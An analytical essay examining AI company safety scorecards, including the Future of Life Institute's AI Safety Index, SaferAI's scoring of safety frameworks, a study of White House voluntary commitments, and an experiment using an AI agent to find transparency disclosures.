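This domain comes closest to measuring disclosure, and the top three companies each got their best grade here. Two of its indicators concern documents that show how a company steers its model, the system prompt and the behaviour specification. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a deployed model receives before a user types anything. A behaviour specification is a longer document on how the company wants its models to act.

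| Company | Grade | System prompts public | Behaviour specification public | Report to the G7 process | EU code of practice | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| OpenAI | B- | No | Yes | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B- | No | No | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | No | No, but promised | No | Declined | Yes |
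| Z.ai | D | No | No | No | No public stance | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | No | No | No | No public stance | No |
| xAI | D | Yes | No | No | Safety chapter only | No |
| DeepSeek | D- | No | No | No | No public stance | No |
| Mistral | D- | No | No | No | Signed | No |

Google DeepMind publishes neither kind of document but has the same B- as OpenAI, whose behaviour specification runs to about 28,000 words. Other evidence must have made up the difference, possibly Google's stated aim of telling governments when a model poses a serious danger that the company hasn't contained. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body.

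A company can also get a good grade here without publishing complete documents. Anthropic's published system prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools its model can use, according to the grading sheet. Several of the ten indicators have little to do with disclosure. One tracks lobbying on AI laws, and others record whether a company has signed a pledge.

### Working back from the letters to the score

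Averaging a company's six published letter grades never gives its published overall score. Anthropic's grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 in the American grade-point system the institute uses. Their average is 2.55, but the published score is 2.66.

The gap arises because the institute averages the reviewers' grades before it turns them into letters. A domain average of 2.6 becomes a C+ but counts as 2.6 in the overall score. Since a C+ covers averages from 2.3 up to the B- boundary at 2.7, Anthropic's six letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

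The institute also always rounds down when it converts scores to letters. For all nine companies, the figure calculated from the letters is lower than the published score, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai. If the institute rounded to the nearest letter, some of the calculated figures should be higher than the published scores. The overall grades fit the same rule, since Anthropic's 2.66 received a C+ although it is closer to a B-.

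The Future of Life Institute stresses that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Both findings depend on its choice to round scores down to a letter grade. If it rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B-, xAI and DeepSeek would pass with a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Rounding down is a normal convention, but the scores are a better guide than the letters. The institute's full report also gives OpenAI a C+ in one paragraph and a C in the tables. The C is correct, because OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 boundary for a C+.

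Readers also can't check every claim about who leads a domain. The institute says that OpenAI leads in Risk Assessment, but the published grades for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all C+. The lead must come from decimals that the scorecard leaves out.

An F covers any average from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral's overall score implies that its six domain averages add up to about 1.98. Its D- in Information Sharing accounts for less than 1.0 of that, so the other five domains, all F's, add up to at least 0.95. That is more than a single F can contribute, so in at least two of those five domains, at least one reviewer must have given Mistral a passing grade.

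### Nobody outside can measure agreement

The institute keeps individual grades confidential. This may make it easier for academics to give low grades to companies they deal with, but it also prevents readers from computing how closely the reviewers agreed. A C could come from a panel that all gave a C, or from one split evenly between A and F. The transparency index reports that its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of items, while the safety index doesn't disclose even how many reviewers graded each domain.

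Reviewers' written comments differed on companies with no whistleblowing policy. Some reviewers found nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there. The resulting grades look odd because Z.ai, with no reported incident, got an F for governance, while Alibaba Cloud got a D- even though reviewers cited a case of retaliation against an employee who reported a sexual assault.

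Without fixed weights, the same fact can also count against one company and not another. The new indicator on military use covers all nine companies, but reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic. The institute notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also dropped their bans on military work, and that xAI and Mistral seek defence contracts. It acknowledges the tension between expert discretion and consistent grades.

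If five reviewers grade a domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, about two steps on the letter scale, the standard error of their average would be 0.7/√5, or about 0.31, which is roughly one step. Averaging six domains would reduce it to about 0.13 if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since the same strict reviewer may grade several domains, though strictness applied equally to every company wouldn't affect the ranking.

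On these assumptions, the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is probably real, but the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means nothing, and neither does a small move across a grade boundary. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and a fall of just 0.03 lowered its grade to a C. If one of seven reviewers marked 0.3 lower than a predecessor, the average would shift by more than that.

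Publishing the number of reviewers and the spread of grades for each domain, without names, would settle much of this.

### What reviewers have to take on trust

The institute says that it can't verify companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. For example, on the indicator for the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, the grading sheet records that Anthropic has fully put into operation most of the policies and safeguards in its framework, and cites Anthropic's own survey answer as the source. The entry for Meta has the same wording. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the work as still in progress. All four entries may be accurate, but a company that rates itself harshly could look worse than one that doesn't.

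Missing evidence makes some grades hard to interpret. In the row on tests for dangerous biological and chemical capabilities, the sheet describes how nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Anthropic's model. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral are just "Not Mentioned", and all three companies failed Risk Assessment. They may have run no such tests, or they may have run some and published nothing. The institute admits that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. An F in this domain is therefore good evidence that a company has told the public almost nothing, but weaker evidence about what it did internally.

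The sheets omit some practices. For example, the institute can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. The institute also warns that the index may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on documents.

The benchmark results don't rely on companies' own claims, but they cover only some current harms. One reviewer called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees and names harms that benchmarks miss, including psychosis and self-harm linked to chatbots, effects on education, and environmental costs. It wants readers to treat benchmark results as a floor. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

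### The briefing on Chinese regulation

Three of the nine companies are Chinese, and most indicators cover practices of American companies, such as publishing a voluntary safety policy. The institute worried that reviewers would read the absence of such documents as indifference to safety. In China the government sets many of the expectations, so a company may have less reason to make its own promises. Each reviewer therefore gets a briefing on the Chinese system, with a summary for each domain.

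The briefing sorts Chinese rules by their legal and practical force. National laws and regulations have the most. Companies that break them can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. Local regulations mainly offer incentives such as subsidies and computing vouchers. Technical standards are formally voluntary, but companies tend to follow them because regulators refer to them when judging whether a company has obeyed the binding rules. Drafts and policy documents have no legal force, though companies often adapt to them early.

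The institute doesn't tell reviewers how to convert this information into grades. It says it isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to keep its own voluntary promise or to follow a draft law, and leaves reviewers to decide. This edition adds similar background on recent laws in California, New York and Illinois.

The briefing doesn't always help the companies. On risk assessment, it reports that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the most extreme risks of advanced AI. A Shanghai standard lists dangers such as help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but it is only a draft. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI, but its regulation doesn't cover models from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere.

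Chinese law requires companies to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities. On incident reporting, the sheet summarizes this law identically for all three companies and doesn't describe what any of them does. That is fair to them as a group, but reviewers can't use it to tell them apart.

The briefing's effect on the grades is hard to see and was probably small. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published safety frameworks, and the institute writes that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". But under the same national laws, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for Safety Frameworks and DeepSeek got an F, so the laws alone can't explain the D- grades. Elsewhere the institute credits the two higher grades to dedicated safety teams.

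### The institute's own stake

Two of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other records whether it has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

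The Future of Life Institute organised that statement, dated 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), shows that Stuart Russell, who is on the panel that grades the companies, signed it. Six weeks after launching this campaign, the institute published the index, which includes support for the campaign as an indicator.

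The institute justifies the indicator by saying that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, especially when it comes from the leadership. That is a reason to care about the answer, but the answer doesn't measure information sharing, because a company could disclose everything about its models and still oppose a ban. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only company head who has signed. The sheet also counts six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories.

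The case for the survey indicator is stronger, because answers to the survey are disclosures and the institute publishes them in full. But a company that replies benefits twice, since it earns credit for replying and its answers supply evidence in other domains. Meta and Google DeepMind, which haven't published their whistleblowing policies, shared details of them in their answers. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the survey was already affecting internal discussions at companies and pointed out that more than half had taken part. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies took part in the previous edition, and the number hasn't grown since.

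If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, getting full marks instead of zero on these two indicators would add 0.8 points to the domain score and 0.13 to the overall score. That is too little to affect most of the ranking, but it could easily have decided fifth place. Z.ai, which answered the survey and whose head signed the statement, beat Alibaba Cloud for that place by 0.01.

The wider objection is that the institute is a campaigner. In early 2023 it called for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. When it released the Summer 2026 grades, Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Axios notes that several of the reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute says it chose its reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest,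 but it doesn't discuss whether a shared outlook might also matter.

One way to test this is to remove Existential Safety, the domain where that outlook should matter most. Multiplying a company's overall score by six gives the sum of its six domain averages. Subtracting the range of scores that its Existential Safety letter allows, then dividing by five, gives a range for its score without that domain. Anthropic's rises to between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, and most of the others rise a little. The order of the companies stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud might swap places. Removing Information Sharing instead, along with the survey and the statement, also preserves the order, with the same exception. A reader who thinks the panel is too alarmed about superintelligence can reasonably discount how low the grades are, but that view gives little reason to doubt the ranking. The test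 can't detect a bias that affects all six domains.

Mistral raised a different complaint with Axios, that the index penalises open models. Its customers can adjust the models and add their own safety controls, and it argues that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding privately what is safe. The complaint is partly fair for the indicator on whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, since a company that releases its weights has little control over that. But Mistral could release open weights and still publish a safety framework, which it committed to do in Seoul, publish a whistleblowing policy, and answer the survey. Those omissions probably explain more of its 0.33 score than the openness of its models does.

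## Checklists for safety frameworks and company promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores, line by line, the safety frameworks that twelve companies published. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Mistral also promised to publish one, but it still hadn't two years later. All six of the paper's authors worked at SaferAI, a French non-profit. The AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's list of topics for its own domain on frameworks.

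The scores leave out six companies that made the promise in Seoul but published nothing: Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Counting them as zeros would have lowered the median score from 18% to about 13.5%.

### Sixty-five criteria

The team scored each framework on 65 criteria. It took them from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed in 2025, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking to advanced AI. Campos founded SaferAI and co-wrote the scoring paper, so the people who designed the yardstick also applied it. The criteria cover four areas, and each area is worth a quarter of the total:

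- **Risk identification:** whether the company lists known risks, searches for unknown ones, and works out step by step how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company accepts, which measurable warning signs it watches, and which safeguards each sign triggers.
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards themselves, including security against theft of the model, controls on misuse, and evidence that the model won't act against its developers.
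- **Risk governance:** who decides, who can object, who audits, and what the board sees.

Criteria within an area have very different weights. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a scoring sheet with the same criteria and weights, lists the weights for one area. Covering the risks described in the research literature is half of the topic of known risks, which is 40% of the area, and the area is a quarter of the total. This criterion therefore counts for 5% of a company's overall score (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). Whether outside parties have the expertise to spot unknown hazards counts for about 0.5% (0.33 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.25). With equal weights, every criterion would count for about 1.5%. SaferAI chose the weights according to its own view of what matters for managing risk.

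Scorers can give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company gets 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. The steps are smaller at the ends because the team wanted to distinguish no mention from a passing one. Hedged wording lowers the score, so a company that says it "may consider" pausing development scores lower than one that promises to pause.

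The team read only the frameworks, so a company can lose points for a practice it has documented elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended testing for unknown risks in a 2022 research paper, but it gets no credit for that because an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it. Counting all published research would also favour large companies, which publish far more of it than small ones.

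### The scores of the twelve frameworks

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
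| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practice of any company, combined | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The bottom row shows an imaginary company that copies the best-scoring passage on every criterion and scores 54%. Stelling and colleagues use it to argue that companies could triple the median score by adopting commitments that a competitor has already made. The basic argument is sound, but 54% is probably a little high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion also favors cases where the scorer was generous.

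Good practice is scattered across the companies. Naver, the South Korean internet company, came second to last overall but scored 90% for its testing schedule, which requires a new evaluation every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold. Nvidia promises regular safety drills. Amazon spends nearly three pages on how it secures its models, including its encryption standards, and has the highest score on that topic, 74%. xAI is the only company to set out a causal path to harm in concrete steps, listing five for biological and chemical weapons. It got 0% for security measures, which it covers in a single general statement.

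Companies do best at describing how they decide whether to release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. No company scored above 10% on looking for dangers it hasn't already listed. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and seven scored zero on internal audit. The median score for measures against a model that escapes its developers' control was 6%.

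Companies also rarely define how much risk they would accept. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which does not use scores, supports this finding. It compares the frameworks with international risk management standards and concludes that companies often do not state what they mean by risk, why they chose a given threshold, or how a test result translates into the severity or likelihood of harm.

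The scores depend on the criteria. In 2023 researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge scored six companies' safety policies against 42 practices recommended by the British government. Anthropic got 82% and Amazon 58%, compared with 34% and 18% from SaferAI. The policies changed between the two assessments, but they are unlikely to have become so much worse. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and expect low scores from a young industry. Anthropic's 34% therefore measures how its policy compares with what SaferAI thinks a nuclear operator or an airline would write down, not the probability of harm.

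### One criterion scored from the text

One criterion in the second area concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To meet it, a company must state its tolerance clearly for each type of danger, in numbers or in words, and a description of a scenario is enough.

Meta scored 75%, the highest mark. For every type of danger, its framework lists outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long-form fraud and scams". xAI scored 50%. It sets its misuse threshold at "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" but sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind scored 10%, because it ties its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

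One could reasonably dispute ranking Meta above xAI. Meta names an outcome but doesn't say how large a loss counts as widespread or what probability it would accept, while xAI gives figures that an outsider could compare with an actual event. The scorers put Meta ahead because it covers every type of danger on its list, and they assess probability under a separate criterion, where no company got more than 10%.

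The published scores also show roughly how much such a judgement matters. On the whole topic of setting a risk tolerance, Meta has 22% and OpenAI 16%. Both got 10% on the probability criterion, and OpenAI got 50% on the criterion described here, 25 points below Meta. If they also tied on the rest of the topic, that gap produced the 6-point difference on the topic, so the criterion carries about a quarter of the topic's weight. The topic is only part of an area that makes up a quarter of the total, so marking Meta down one step would lower its overall score by less than 1.5 points. Meta leads Google DeepMind by about three quarters of a point. A few judgements of this kind could reverse the order of those two companies, but could not close the 12-point gap between OpenAI and Meta.

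### What the scorers concede

Stelling and colleagues admit that a framework may not match what the company does. xAI commits in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Other companies may do more than they write down.

They also admit that they record whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company can earn points for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything. This slightly understates what the scale measures, since the top marks require detail and rigour, and hedged wording loses points. A score is best read as a measure of how fully and firmly a company has written down its commitments, and it can't show whether the safeguards would work.

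A California law, SB-53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so companies now have a legal reason to write "may" where they used to write "will". The team is right that a vague commitment gives outsiders little to check, but when a checklist rewards firm wording, a falling score could reflect more cautious lawyers as well as weaker safety work.

Finally, they admit that scoring takes judgement, since the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't sharp. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. No two people scored the same items separately, so there is no inter-rater agreement figure like the one for the transparency index.

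For each of its 780 scores (12 companies on 65 criteria), the team publishes the quoted passage, its full reasoning and a suggested improvement. The notes total more than 100,000 words, about 130 per score. A reader who thinks Meta's 75% should be 50% can see why the scorers chose 75%, change the number and recalculate. This isn't possible with the AI Safety Index, because its reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

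The notes don't show how often a second team would reach the same scores, though a team could easily use them to rescore a sample of, say, fifty. They also can't resolve the other two concessions, because the reasoning in them is based on the same documents.

The marks on individual criteria are useful for checking one conflict of interest. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, and G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes. G42 got 90% for its risk committee, annual external audits and security thresholds. Its framework names the committee's members and promises the audits, so the marks look earned. Advice from the people who wrote the checklist probably helped G42 produce a document that fits it, much as the example answers helped companies fill in the transparency index's form.

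Some researchers compare the same documents without scoring them. METR is a non-profit that tests advanced models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the policies share, such as conditions for halting development and plans for when to run tests. This avoids arguments over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, but it makes the halting clauses look more alike than they are. OpenAI promises to stop further development at its critical threshold, while xAI says that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, and only if the risks are unjustifiable. No company got more than 50% on SaferAI's criterion for halting.

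### SaferAI's ratings

The paper is a longer version of the ratings that SaferAI publishes on its website for a wider audience. In the first round, published in October 2024, SaferAI graded companies out of 5. All of them were far from "strong", which required a score above 4, according to its post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*.

SaferAI moved to the 65 criteria and the percentage scale for its second round in July 2025 (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). The round covered twelve companies in the same four areas, and the Future of Life Institute summarised the result in its newsletter as weak to very weak practices everywhere.

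Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024. This is poor evidence of decline, because SaferAI changed its method between the rounds. In 2024 it gave credit for any public document, including system cards and research papers, and in 2025 it counted only the frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish a lot of research, so the change could lower their scores more than those of most companies.

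The July 2025 ratings and the paper are easier to compare. Anthropic scored 35% in the ratings and 34% in the paper, Meta went from 22% to 21%, and xAI went from 18% to 16%. OpenAI scored 33% in both, and Google DeepMind scored 20% in both. The paper essentially repeats the ratings, with updates for companies that revised their frameworks and an explanation of the reasoning.

The scores for single areas moved much more. xAI's score for risk identification rose from 5% in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 sheet to 22% in the paper, probably because xAI replaced a draft framework with a final version that August. Its overall score still fell slightly, so it must have scored lower in other areas, and the final version does omit the draft's specific capability thresholds. Over the same period, Meta's score for risk identification fell from 33% to 23%. To tell whether Meta's document or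 the scorers' reading of it had changed, a reader has to check the notes on each criterion.

The table above records 2025 results, and SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. Anthropic, the company at the top, has also changed its policy since it was scored. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. The old version earned 50% on the halting criterion, a joint top mark. The Future of Life Institute judges that the new version weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause and wants the company to reverse the change. It reports similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, where some commitments now depend on what competitors do.

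Part of that retreat was already visible in 2025. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that let the company take competitors' safeguards into account when setting its own. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer released an equally dangerous model without protection, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. A scorer can deduct points for such a clause, but if several companies have one, each can lower its standards because another did.

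### Promises to the White House

Companies also make promises outside their own policies. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on the eight commitments. It splits the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the White House text, and gives each company one point or none on each indicator. The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the four authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also lead the transparency index, which uses a similar method.

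The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%). The ranking's figure of 36.7% for Adobe is a misprint, since the published averages add up only if Adobe has 50%.

The lowest average was for protecting model weights. Eleven companies scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. A zero means only that the team found no evidence published by the end of 2024 that met the rule. A company may have published something too vague to count, or something the team didn't find.

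Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, and only the lower one is possible. The commitment has three indicators, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. Only five earned any, and none earned all three, so the total is at most 10 points, or 20.8%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each. If Google and Amazon earned one each, the total is 8 points, or 17%.

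The companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to publish how. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting requires disclosure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it is still fair to judge well-publicised promises by public evidence. They also concede that full openness about security could undermine it, but reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably reveal a little more without harm. That is a good reason to ask for more disclosure, but a score of zero still can't show that a company broke its promise, so the study only partly answers the question in its title.

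Other points were too easy to earn. Companies that don't make image, audio or video models received all four points for marking such content as AI-generated, because they had nothing to mark. Apple, which does make such models, received none of those four points and earned only four of 30 points in total. Every company also got a point for joining a government consortium on AI safety.

Vague promises were the hardest to score. The companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams" and "protecting children" without defining either. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the promise. Meta got the point on children for working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The rule for trust and safety teams was stricter.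 A company had to identify its team and show that the team had resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection did.

This vagueness shows in how often the scorers disagreed. Two authors scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which they call substantial. Because points were awarded on about 53% of items, two scorers would agree by chance about half the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.51. The same calculation gives 0.78 for the 2025 transparency index. Part of the difference must come from the questions, since the transparency team could rewrite troublesome indicators, while Wang and colleagues had to use the White House's wording.

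The disagreements average about seven per company. If the team had settled each with a coin toss, a company's score would typically have moved by 4 or 5 percentage points, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means little. The gap between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which average 74%, and the other ten companies, which average 41%, is much more reliable. Membership earned most of the six a point for sharing information on risks, but that accounts for only about 3 of the 33 percentage points.

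The gap doesn't show that the Forum makes companies keep their promises. Its members are the largest developers, with the staff to publish documents, and the commitments were written with companies like them in mind. The first version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and most of the other signatories were never going to build such models. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit each company's place in the industry, define what counts as fulfilment, and require a public report, for example six months after signing. Such a report could explain what a company changed because of the promise, which a score based on existing documents can't show.

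### Scores that nobody updates

A website that presents itself as a running scoreboard can go out of date less noticeably than a dated, one-time study like this one. AI Lab Watch scored companies on a wide range of safety practices, and a related site, AI Safety Claims, examined what companies claimed about the safety of their models. Both were last updated in September 2025.

The sites recorded details that formal indices tend to miss. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published a month later, no longer contained those thresholds. To notice this, someone had to read both versions and the test results within a few weeks of each other. An annual index could easily have covered only the final document.

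AI Lab Watch's percentages are still quoted, for example by Stelling and colleagues, who cite its 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. Neither figure reflects anything published after September 2025, including Meta's more recent framework, in which the Future of Life Institute found more detail on how the company identifies risks. Anyone who quotes the figures now should give that date.

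## Coding disclosures by machine

Scores go out of date mainly because people have to read the documents. The 2025 transparency index took a year, and Wan and colleagues say collecting more than a thousand disclosures takes months of expert time. They tested whether an AI agent, a language model that can run searches and open files by itself, could do some of the reading.

### The agent in the transparency index

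The agent ran on Claude 4 and covered the six companies that hadn't written their own reports. It took one indicator at a time. Its instructions gave the indicator's definition, scoring rule and example answer, and listed the company's own web domains, including its pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. The list enforced the human team's rule that only a company's own publications count.

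The agent could run up to ten searches per indicator, or 1,000 per company, using the results of each to refine the next. It had instructions to open model cards and technical reports in full instead of relying on search snippets. For each indicator, it returned a score of 0 or 1, a confidence figure, the evidence with web addresses, a list of missing information and a justification. It was supposed to give a 1 only if the company clearly met every criterion.

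Meanwhile, the team searched for the same information by hand. It then compared the two sets of findings and marked, for each indicator, whether they were about the same or one side had found more. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the number of indicators on which people found more, and the second is the number on which the agent did.

| Company | Upstream (34) | Model (30) | Downstream (36) | All 100 |
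|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 8 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 14 | 16 / 16 |
| Anthropic | 2 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 2 / 10 | 9 / 13 |
| DeepSeek | 4 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 2 / 5 | 9 / 11 |
| Midjourney | 1 / 0 | 0 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 4 / 8 |
| Mistral | 0 / 0 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 12 | 6 / 17 |
| xAI | 2 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 8 | 4 / 13 |
| Total | 17 / 3 | 15 / 23 | 16 / 52 | 48 / 78 |

The agent and the human team did equally well on 474 of the 600 items (79%). On average, the agent missed information that the team found on 8 indicators per company and found information that the team missed on 13. The agent did better than the team for every company except Alibaba, where they tied.

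Two thirds of the agent's extra finds were for downstream questions, where the answers are short and scattered. A developer may put its bug bounty, its policy on regional differences and its list of promises to governments on separate pages of a large website. The agent ran a new search for each question, and it probably kept reading where a tired person would have stopped.

People did much better on the upstream indicators. Wan and colleagues think this is because the answers are usually in a few long documents that a searcher has to read closely. The results fit that explanation, since 12 of the 17 upstream misses concerned Alibaba and DeepSeek, which disclosed more about how they built their models than the other four companies did. But there was also more information to miss about those two companies, since Mistral and Midjourney, for example, earned no upstream points. Language could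 have contributed too, because some of the two Chinese companies' documents weren't in English. The test can't separate these causes. Newer models may read long documents better than Claude 4 did.

### Why people still checked every item

The human team's mistakes were mostly omissions. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't. Wan and colleagues give no examples, but a plausible one would be a privacy policy that promises deletion without covering training data. The agent wrote much more than the team did, which left more room for irrelevant findings.

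Judging relevance often took deep expertise, so Wan and colleagues reviewed everything the agent retrieved. They believe that agents could cut costs dramatically, but they don't report how many findings they threw out or how long the review took, so it is unclear how much time this agent saved.

The comparison also wasn't blind. Members of the team judged whether their own side or the agent had found more, and they could presumably tell which findings came from which side.

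### Finding information and awarding points

The experiment tested whether a machine can find disclosures, but it didn't settle whether a machine can score them. The agent scored every item 0 or 1, but Wan and colleagues didn't use those scores or report how often they matched the published ones.

Percentage agreement with the published scores could overstate how well a machine codes disclosures. The six companies earned 150 of a possible 600 points, so a machine that scored every item zero would match the published scores on 75% of items. That is not far below the 89.4% agreement between the two human scorers, but the machine's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.

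Finding more information does not necessarily raise a developer's score. The agent found more than people did on 13 of xAI's indicators, and xAI scored 14 points in total. Several of those points were for basics, such as terms of use, that people would almost certainly have found too. Many of the agent's finds must therefore have added detail on indicators that still scored zero.

### Studies in which the machine gives the score

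Earlier studies counted the contents of model cards on a large scale. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites one study of 32,111 cards, in which environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among the sections developers filled in least often, and another of 61,665 cards, of which 16.8% had an ethics section. Newer studies use a language model to judge what the documents disclose.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) scored 50 models for less than $3 in total. For each topic, their program searches the web and passes the results to three language models. Each model labels the documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the program takes the majority label. It then adds up the topic scores using fixed weights. Topics on safety testing, such as whether the model deceives users or resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, make up 25% of the total,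 and topics on critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, make up 20%. Mamirov and colleagues report using 23 topics, but their table of weights lists 36.

The 50 models lost the most points on tests for deception, 148 of a possible 200 (four per model). They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and 116 of 200 on child safety.

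Majority voting removes some random errors. If each of the three models independently mislabelled 20% of topics, at least two would be wrong on about 10%. But all three use the same search results, so if the search misses a document, they will probably all label the topic as absent. Since there are three labels, each model can also choose a different one, which leaves no majority.

Mamirov and colleagues describe validating the program on several types of model, including image models and closed systems. That shows it can handle varied documents, but not that a person would have chosen the same labels. This matters because some of the program's results look very different from those of human scorers. The program scores xAI at about 80%, among the best providers, but xAI tied for last on the transparency index.

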